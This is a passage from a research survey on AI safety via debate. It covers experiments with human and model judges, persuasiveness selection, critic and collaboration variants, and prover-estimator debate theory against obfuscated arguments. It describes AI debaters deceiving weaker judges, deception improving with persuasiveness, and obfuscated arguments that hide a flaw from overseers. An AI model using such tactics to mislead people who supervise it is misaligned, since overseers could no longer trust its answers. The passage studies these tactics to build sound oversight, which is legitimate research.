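Debate did not beat consultancy when GPT-4 argued. The model quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much worse at engaging with its opponent's points.

The GPT-4 consultant was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges can recognize a wrong answer from a clumsy lie, but an honest, unconvincing argument for the right answer leaves them in doubt.

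Michael and colleagues read the four accuracies as a trend in which accuracy rises under debate and falls under consultancy as the arguing improves from GPT-4's level to that of skilled people. Debate would have to show this pattern to work with stronger systems. But the figures for GPT-4 do not differ significantly from those for people in either format, so the trend was still a guess in 2023. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used better models arguing over the same kind of hidden story and found that human judges made fewer errors under debate.

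### Judges who cannot program

The New York group next tested debate with judges who lacked a skill the debaters had. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, one of its members describes two pilots in which five people who had never programmed saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. Either two language models argued for opposing answers, or one model argued for an answer picked at random. Judges could search the web.

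Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in eight of the ten debates in each pilot. They were right in all ten consultancies with GPT-4 Turbo arguing, and in nine of ten with Claude 3 Opus arguing and harder questions. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that looks as if it converts a number to another base but subtracts where it should divide. For example, it converts 8 to base 3 as 222 instead of 22.

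The group dropped the project because the models would not lie well enough. One consultant, assigned to defend the claim that the text "Hello world" passed a test for sentences beginning with "I", resorted to citing an "abstract evaluative condition". Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder questions the honest model made too many mistakes. The post's author did not count these failures against debate, since a consultant that hardly ever fools anyone cannot test a method for catching deception. That seems right, but it means the pilots did not test whether judges without a skill can supervise a capable liar who has it.

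### Judges who already hold a view

Michael and colleagues listed among the limitations of their study that people reading an unfamiliar story have no opinion to defend. Two later groups recruited people who did have opinions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. Some were awkward for people with mainstream views, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds with access to sources, and judges could question them after each round. In the consultancies, one copy argued for a side picked at random. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.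 The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by seven points. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, because they did 15 points better with debate than with consultancy, while sceptics did only five points better. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant with the wrong answer contradicted a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge stayed right only 39.5% of the time. The two groups also started within a few points of each other, so general opinions about the pandemic had little bearing on these particular claims,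 and the study was a milder test of debate against prejudice than it sounds.

Judges' confidence also matched outcomes more closely after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

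Carro and colleagues wanted claims where a false general belief would lead people to a false specific answer. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than restrictions on an existing market. About half the participants held the true general belief and half the false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words, and each participant read one debate.

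Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and the debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 people. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Its improvement is statistically significant, but its advantage over the consultancy group is much less certain, because chance could easily produce the nine-point gap in final accuracy with groups of this size.

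Other participants read a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the correction carries over, though the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%. Combining the judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in those groups.

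### Models judging the same claims

Carro and colleagues also had eight language models judge the debates. These are the results for some of the models when the researchers gave them no starting belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
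| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The larger models mostly knew the answers already, so debate could add little. To imitate misinformed people, the researchers then instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro still improved, from 50.3% to 60.1% correct overall. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched, falling from 13.1% to 8.1% correct with the false belief and rising from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true one. The models had been told to answer from their assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if the reasons were good enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have followed one of these instructions more than the other.

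When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 served as judges and had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave up its answer more often than one that was alone in being wrong. In panels of seven judges built from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges were also assigned different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

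Rahman and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result by giving GPT-4o personas based on the age, politics and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. With these personas, it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debates, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the human participants. Carro and colleagues suspect that models do well on such claims largely because the facts were in their training data. Developers could not rely on this for questions beyond what the judge has learned.

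### From a hidden story to a superhuman system

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) explained the reasoning behind these tests. If a method lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts could use it to get reliable answers beyond their own level.

Judging a debate about a hidden text is very different from supervising a superhuman system. A judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts but could follow any argument about them, and also has quotations that neither side can fake. Someone supervising a superhuman system may lack the concepts, and there may be nothing to quote. Michael and colleagues were unsure how their result would carry over to gaps in reasoning or persuasion, or to knowledge learned from very many examples, a problem that had already worried Barnes and Christiano. Carro's study comes closer in one respect, because the debaters had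 no private document and simply knew more than the judges. People who had read those debates were still wrong about the claims more than four times in ten.

The choice of consultancy as the baseline also matters because a real model, unlike a consultant, is usually right. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which any oversight method had helped people more than freely consulting a modern frontier model. Carro's 2026 study also used a consultant with an assigned side. On its claims, GPT-5.2 alone was right 84.9% of the time, far more often than people who had read a debate. Defenders of debate can reply that relying on the model's answers takes its honesty for granted, and a method of supervision has to work when nobody can do that. The reply is fair, but it means the case for debate depends on how well debate works against a determined and skilful liar.

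None of these experiments included a highly skilled dishonest debater. The language models had been trained to be helpful and honest, and the New York students, though good debaters, had only a few months to practise. Michael and colleagues wrote that their debaters might have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on it too early. The researchers doubted that anyone could search properly for such a strategy until AI systems could debate well.

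## Language models as debaters before weaker judges, 2024 to 2026

By early 2024, language models argued well enough that researchers could deliberately make them more persuasive and test how this affected judges' verdicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, reports that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts from judges who had not read the text under dispute. When researchers let the judge see everything the debaters saw, the gains shrank, and debate sometimes did harm. All the debates in this line of work were inference-only, so no model learned from the verdicts.

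### Making debaters more persuasive

The questions came from the same science-fiction stories that the New York University group had used. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, writing at the same time and using up to 150 words each per round. A consultant could use 300 words per round, so the judge read about the same amount in a consultancy as in a debate. A program checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only the quotations that matched.

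Khan and colleagues used two methods to make debaters more persuasive without retraining them. The more effective one, best-of-N selection, works like this:

1. The debater writes N versions of its next argument, for example 16.
2. A second model, which has not read the story either, sees each version beside a dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong."
3. The second model's output gives a probability that it would pick the debater's side.
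4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

In the other method, critique and refinement, a model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft. The scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite its argument.

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of this selection and rewriting. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge picks, so calculating them doesn't require an answer key.

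Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to interpret the ratings. Models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. In debates between copies of the same model on 400 new questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

By contrast, as selection made consultants more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because their arguments for wrong answers improved most. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so they have more room to improve at deception. Debaters can improve at deception in the same way, but their honest opponents also get better at answering them.

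### Accuracy against each baseline

The table gives accuracy with the most persuasive debaters and consultants. The model judge and the debaters were all GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The 21 human judges had passed a selection test.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
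| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% |

The score for people who read the whole story comes from earlier readers of the same dataset. The researchers filtered their own questions for clear answers, so they expected people to score higher on those.

Debate's advantage depends on what it is compared with. Both human and model judges scored 28 points higher with debate than with only the question. Compared with consultancy, debate's advantage was 22 points for the model but only ten for people, who were much better than the model at seeing through a consultant.

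Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. This result did not support the view Irving had come to hold, that keeping the judge silent was a mistake. The judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Keeping only the verdicts in which they were at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

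The human judges got 161 of 953 judgements wrong. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

In another test, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only verified quotations, less accurately when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurately when it saw only arguments. Being able to explain themselves helped debaters with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate in later rounds.

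Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from two opponents choosing evidence that neither could fake. Khan and colleagues accept that without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and they expect useful versions of debate to rely on trusted documents, data or simulations.

### When the judge sees everything

Khan and colleagues also describe earlier trials in which nothing was hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 debated itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten public tests, the judge did worse than GPT-4 did by answering directly, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With GPT-4 as debater and Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic, as judge, debate did not help. The judge could ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge. Debaters told to defend a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question often conceded,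 and rewording their instructions did not stop them.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this contrast more thoroughly, using nine tasks with 128 questions from each and about five million language model calls.

| Type of task | Tasks | What the judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA, very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation | the text |
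| Questions alone | MMLU; GSM8K, school mathematics; PrOntoQA, artificial logic puzzles; TruthfulQA; GPQA without the explanation | only ability |
| Questions with images | MMMU, college-level questions | only ability |

The debaters and consultants were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. On questions about a text the judge could not see, debate also clearly improved accuracy over direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the text.

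On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle judges most informative because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped those judges little or not at all. On the questions with images, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

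Debaters' persuasiveness also affected judges' accuracy less here than in Khan's experiment. On questions about a text, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On questions without a text, the ratings were closer together and accuracy hardly changed.

The judge's mistakes suggest why a result from debates about text hidden from the judge might not carry over to debates where the judge is less able than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. A debater can supply a missing fact by quoting it, but pointing out a bad inference only helps a judge who can recognise one.

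These debates had three rounds of free argument and no recursion, so they provide little evidence on whether narrowing a dispute step by step could make up for a judge's weak reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation, that developers tune models to answer questions and seldom to judge arguments. If so, giving models some training as judges might reveal a benefit that these experiments missed. The evidence is mixed. Four example debates raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by six points in Khan's experiment, but six examples made no significant difference in Kenton's.

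### What debate should have to beat

Debate beat consultancy in every comparison in Kenton's study, but some of those wins came from how consultancy works. When the consultant's side is assigned at random, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right half the time, however much the consultant knows. A model that chooses its own answer is right more often. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions given alone and 71% of questions with images.

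Direct answering is a tougher baseline than consultancy because it shows whether the judge learned anything useful from the debate. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief was less accurate after reading debates than when it answered directly. It judged 79.0% of claims correctly after debates and 76.6% after consultancies. A comparison with consultancy alone would therefore slightly favor debate, though the difference is not significant.

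Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would be significantly higher accuracy than direct answering, or accuracy as high as the judge's own when the judge can read the text, but they found neither.

A more realistic comparison used only the sessions in which a model had argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In the version called open consultancy, that model is the judge's only adviser. In open debate, a second model has to oppose it. Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they agreed with the model defending its own choice slightly less often when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

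An invented example shows why this could matter in training. Suppose an adviser is right on 84 questions out of 100. In open consultancy, the judge agrees with the adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. In open debate, the judge agrees 80% of the time when the adviser is right and 50% of the time when the adviser is wrong.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
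| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 77 | 75 |
| Chance of approval for a right answer | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of approval for a wrong answer | 90% | 50% |

The judge is slightly more accurate when the adviser has no opponent, but training the adviser on the judge's approval would then not reward it for being right. With debate, the judge reaches two fewer correct verdicts in this example, but the training rewards favor true answers. Judge accuracy alone can therefore understate how useful debate is as a source of training rewards. In the real results, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on questions about a text. On the other tasks, the best judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

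### When a critic helps

By 2026, researchers were asking when debate helps rather than whether it does. In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. On coding and reasoning tasks, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers, without their arguments, did at least as well as judges in either format. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency.

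In May, Elasky and colleagues reported a more favourable result with a clearer condition. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and both then argued before a weaker judge, which labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither copy had to argue against its own assessment. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer argued alone.

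The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. A judge gets one F1 score for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and macro-F1 is their average. Each score combines precision (the share of answers the judge put in the category that belong there) and recall (the share of answers belonging in the category that the judge put there). If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it finds none of the wrong solutions and so scores zero on "incorrect".

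The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves, based on a review of the transcripts.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
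| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those pairings also checked less once they had the critic's opinion, which they summarised as if it were a witness's testimony. In the other three pairings, judges treated the criticism as a claim to check, and most of their improvement came from approving fewer wrong solutions.

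Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to label answers, using one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. In the 2018 theory, each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. Further exchanges showed no such benefit in this study, or when Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one.

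The study covers only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together in all of them, so it cannot show which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a set of mathematics problems and described the condition as a threshold in the weaker judge's capability, above which debate beats consultancy. That fits Gemma 7B's poor results in Kenton's study and Carro's finding that three small open models all became less accurate after reading debates, though only one did so significantly.

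In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. With scores this close, developers could use the critic's verdict directly. The usual reason not to is that they trust the weaker judge more, because it might notice if a stronger critic tried to mislead it. Elasky's critics were not trying to mislead anyone, so the study does not show how well a judge would detect such attempts.

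### Cooperation instead of opposition

If opponents mostly help by finding mistakes, they might find them better by working together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using two different models and a much weaker judge. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly.

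In their version of debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differed, and could adopt each other's answer. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns, and the judge then read the discussion and answered. This is the average accuracy:

| Who answered, and with what help | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
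|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The stronger model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the lead of 62.1% over 49.2%. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would give 50%, so the judges learned very little from debate about which model to believe. They did better when they read the two models' arguments without any exchange between the models. Disagreement resolution was more accurate still, but less accurate than always accepting the stronger model's answer.

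The weak judge also had little effect on the result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. With stronger judges, debate was about three points ahead.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are about equally vulnerable to a dishonest model. Their data give some reason to doubt the second claim. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer on about 86% of the turns when it held the correct one. A model that gives way so easily would be a poor defence against a partner that kept insisting on a falsehood, whereas debate forces the honest side to keep objecting, so the judge at least hears the objection. Jiang and colleagues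 acknowledge the danger of what they call agreement traps, where both models settle on a wrong answer.

### What untrained debaters leave open

The evidence for debate is strongest when the judge lacks facts that both debaters can quote. When the judge lacks ability, debate helps in some pairings of models, and the studies disagree on how often. None of this work tests the central claim about training, that rewarding a model for winning debates will make it more honest.

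Best-of-N selection, the nearest substitute for training, gave mixed results. In Khan's experiment, stronger selection led to better verdicts. In Kenton's, choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate, which the researchers called a mildly negative sign for training. Choosing among a few drafts also limits a debater to arguments it would already write, while long training could produce tactics that an untrained model would never try.

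Like the models in the New York experiments, the debaters in Khan's and Kenton's studies had already learned to be honest, which handicaps the one that has to lie.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that works on scalable oversight, notes that most public experiments test whether debate helps a judge, not what training on debate does to the models. The group worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models may become convincing faster than they become accurate. In an early test of such training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters learned to win, but not when consultants were trained instead.

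## Theoretical answers to obfuscated arguments, 2023 to 2026

Theorists call a debate's rules sound if wrong answers cannot win, and complete if an honest debater can always defend the right answer. Obfuscated arguments seemed to force a choice between the two, because a judge could guard against them only by also rejecting long honest arguments.

From 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind worked with Irving on debate rules that would give some of both. They found two sets of rules, each of which protects against dishonest debaters but places an added burden on the honest one.

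### Writing the argument out in full

The first set, doubly-efficient debate, does not use recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* limits the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation but lets the dishonest one compute without limit. It models human judgement as an oracle, which answers yes or no to any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters have learned to predict the oracle's answers, so the paper counts only the judge's questions to real people as use of human judgement.

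Take a model that drafts contracts. One misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so a good training signal depends on every line, and no developer can pay lawyers to read every line of every draft. The debate would run as follows:

1. Alice produces the draft with a full justification, in steps small enough for a person to judge one at a time.
2. Bob accepts it or points to one step as wrong.
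3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

If the justification has a million steps, the honest debaters have to work through all of them, but people still judge only a fixed number. A dishonest debater cannot obfuscate, because no step depends on a further hidden argument. Bob can go through the steps, predict how a person would judge each one, and stop at the bad one.

This result requires the opponent. Older theorems show that a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful prover, but only when the computation has an exact mathematical definition. They fail once a step depends on a black box such as human judgement.

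People also disagree with one another, so the theorists added a version for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and puts the chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it at 75%. Bob objects, so the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw. The protocol works only if the conclusion is not too sensitive to such figures. If moving every step's probability by one point can move the conclusion's probability by up to K points, the number of human judgements grows with K squared. For an argument of a million steps, the saving therefore disappears once K reaches about a thousand. The published formula also has large constants, and requires more than eight million judgements of the disputed step even when K is 1. The number of judgements is constant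 only in that it stops growing with the length of the argument.

### When nobody can write the argument out

Barnes and Christiano had worried about arguments that are short in a model's own terms but impossibly long in human terms. Doubly-efficient debate does not handle these arguments, because Alice has to produce the long version. In a 2024 post about oracles, the theorists described this gap with a second black box that represents the model's learned know-how. In one step, this box can answer questions that a person would need many steps to settle, or it can answer "I don't know".

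Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 of these quick steps, and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify, so the full justification has a million steps. With one level of recursion, Alice writes out her 1,000 quick steps, Bob disputes one, and she writes out only the 1,000 steps beneath it, for 2,000 in total. More levels would save far more. But if the second black box answers "I don't know" for all 1,000 quick steps, Bob cannot tell which to dispute, and the saving is lost.

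The post explored one possible solution, letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of sub-problem she relies on. In the RSA example, Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor of the result. He knows the answer and she does not, so her claim to have checked such ranges seems unfounded.

This requires Bob to make solved examples that Alice cannot tell from the real problem, and sometimes he can't. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. If the problem is to find an input that scrambles to some fixed pattern, Bob cannot make a solved example without solving the problem himself. But if the target pattern changes from one problem to the next, he can pick an input first and use its scrambled form as the target. One reader pointed out that the fresh copy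 could say "I don't know". The theorists answered that this would count against Alice only if Bob's examples were as hard as the real problem, and that they did not know how to state that condition in a useful form. They were working on a different protocol.

### Prover–estimator debate

That protocol appeared in June 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). By then Irving was at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is, rather than find the flaw, and Alice decides where the debate goes next.

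1. Alice makes a claim. Bob says how probable it is, and Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right. She earns a small reward for agreement between his figure and her claim.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The judge works out what these figures imply for the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ the other way, she loses.
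5. Alice picks a sub-claim and says in which direction Bob's figure for it is wrong. The sub-claim becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat at higher stakes.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and that verdict takes the place of Bob's new figures.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose first that Alice is telling the truth, and Bob tries to win by putting her claim at 40%. She offers three true sub-claims, any two of which would establish it. If Bob gives each an honest 95% and treats them as independent, his figures imply 99% for the claim, and Alice is rewarded for the 59-point gap. To stay consistent with 40%, he has to put each sub-claim at about 43%, which is 57 points too low. Alice then picks one of them and continues. Eventually Bob has to give an accurate probability, or a person gives one in the last round, and by then the stakes are higher than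 everything he has won so far.

Suppose Alice is lying and obfuscates. Her claim depends on four sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to choose one to attack and was wrong three times out of four. Now he can give the first a 75% chance of being true, the second a 67% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are true. If all three are true, the fourth is certainly false. These figures correctly give Alice's claim a 0% chance, and they give each sub-claim taken singly a 75% chance. Alice has to pick one sub-claim and say how Bob's probability for it is wrong. If she says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 in the three cases out of four where the sub-claim is true and loses 0.75 in the fourth, so she gains nothing on average.

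Bob therefore only needs to be unsure about the right subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, compares him to a reviewer of code that packs a whole task into one giant function. The reviewer can be confident that the code contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either.

### What the honest side needs

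Alice's task becomes harder, because Bob can now defeat an argument by slightly doubting many parts of it. Suppose her claim is true but depends on ten steps that must all hold. Bob gives the claim a 40% probability. To be consistent, he has to give each step about 91%, nine points below the truth. If each step rests on ten more, he needs to give each of those about 99.1%. When a person judges one of these smaller steps, Bob is off by less than one point, although he was off by 60 points on the claim.

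The protocol therefore assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims produce only small errors in the probability of the claim. The original definition required the claim's error to be a fraction of the largest error among the sub-claims. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in that definition. The new one measures how many times larger the claim's error can become when Bob arranges his errors to have the largest combined effect. In the table, Bob assigns a probability of 90% to each of three true sub-claims.

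| What the claim needs | Claim's probability if Bob's errors are independent | Lowest probability Bob can arrange | Growth in error per round | Rough number of debates needed over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 97.2% | 85% | 1.5 | 58 |
| All three | 72.9% | 70% | 3 | 59,049 |

The last column follows from how the protocol compensates for shrinking errors. Each round, it raises the stakes by the same factor as the error can grow, so the reward for the original answer becomes a tiny share of the total. Ignoring constants, the number of debates needed before training receives a usable signal is about that factor raised to the power of the number of rounds. For an argument in which every sub-claim must hold, this is no better than letting Bob attack sub-claims at random.

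The theorems promise different things to the different parties.

- **An honest Alice** gets at least a minimum average reward against any Bob, however much he can compute. Her argument must be stable, and she must know the answer to every sub-claim in it.
- **Bob, against a lying Alice,** has some strategy that keeps her reward close to what her correct answers earn, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. It takes somewhat more computation than hers. The extra cost rises steeply with the number of sub-claims in each round, by a factor of at least 256 for four and about a million for ten, so Alice must not list many.
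- **The developer** gets a correct answer on more than 95% of questions, given a tolerance of 1%, if training reaches the point where Bob plays his best reply to Alice and she has chosen her strategy with that reply in mind. Alice's average reward also shows whether this has happened, since it falls below a known threshold if she has no stable arguments to offer.

All of this holds on average over many questions. On any single question the judge may still reward the wrong side.

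Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob's strategy exists by building it with a procedure that corrects his probabilities each time Alice could have distinguished them from the truth. They point out that nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. Training would have to find a good strategy for Bob in some other way.

An argument can often be made more stable by using several pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote, an idea John von Neumann proposed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The evidence must then be independent, which the protocol cannot check. If three studies all repeat one faulty measurement, a vote among them adds nothing, and a false claim can pass. The theorists describe stability as necessary for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe, though they accept that safety requires independent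 evidence when stability comes from voting. Mathematical proofs suit the method poorly because one wrong step ruins them, so the theorists suggest having the debaters write computer-checkable proofs for these and keeping debate for less exact claims.

### Whether this solved the problem

Barnes commented on the summary soon after it appeared. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed.

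Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, was less ready to concede. He asked Barnes whether she had always known that the problem affects only completeness. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments probably had not, and that the result should significantly change their views. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. Her 2020 post with Christiano was about telling a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones, and it did not rule out that a judge could be safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in that post.

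The physics arguments support Barnes's point, because a single error could invalidate even the honest ones, and stability rules out arguments with that structure. In reply to another reader, she said that an argument must be both stable and compact, which excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving added a third requirement, that Alice must really know the answers to her sub-claims. Without it, he wrote, one could use algebra to make any problem seem to have plenty of independent evidence.

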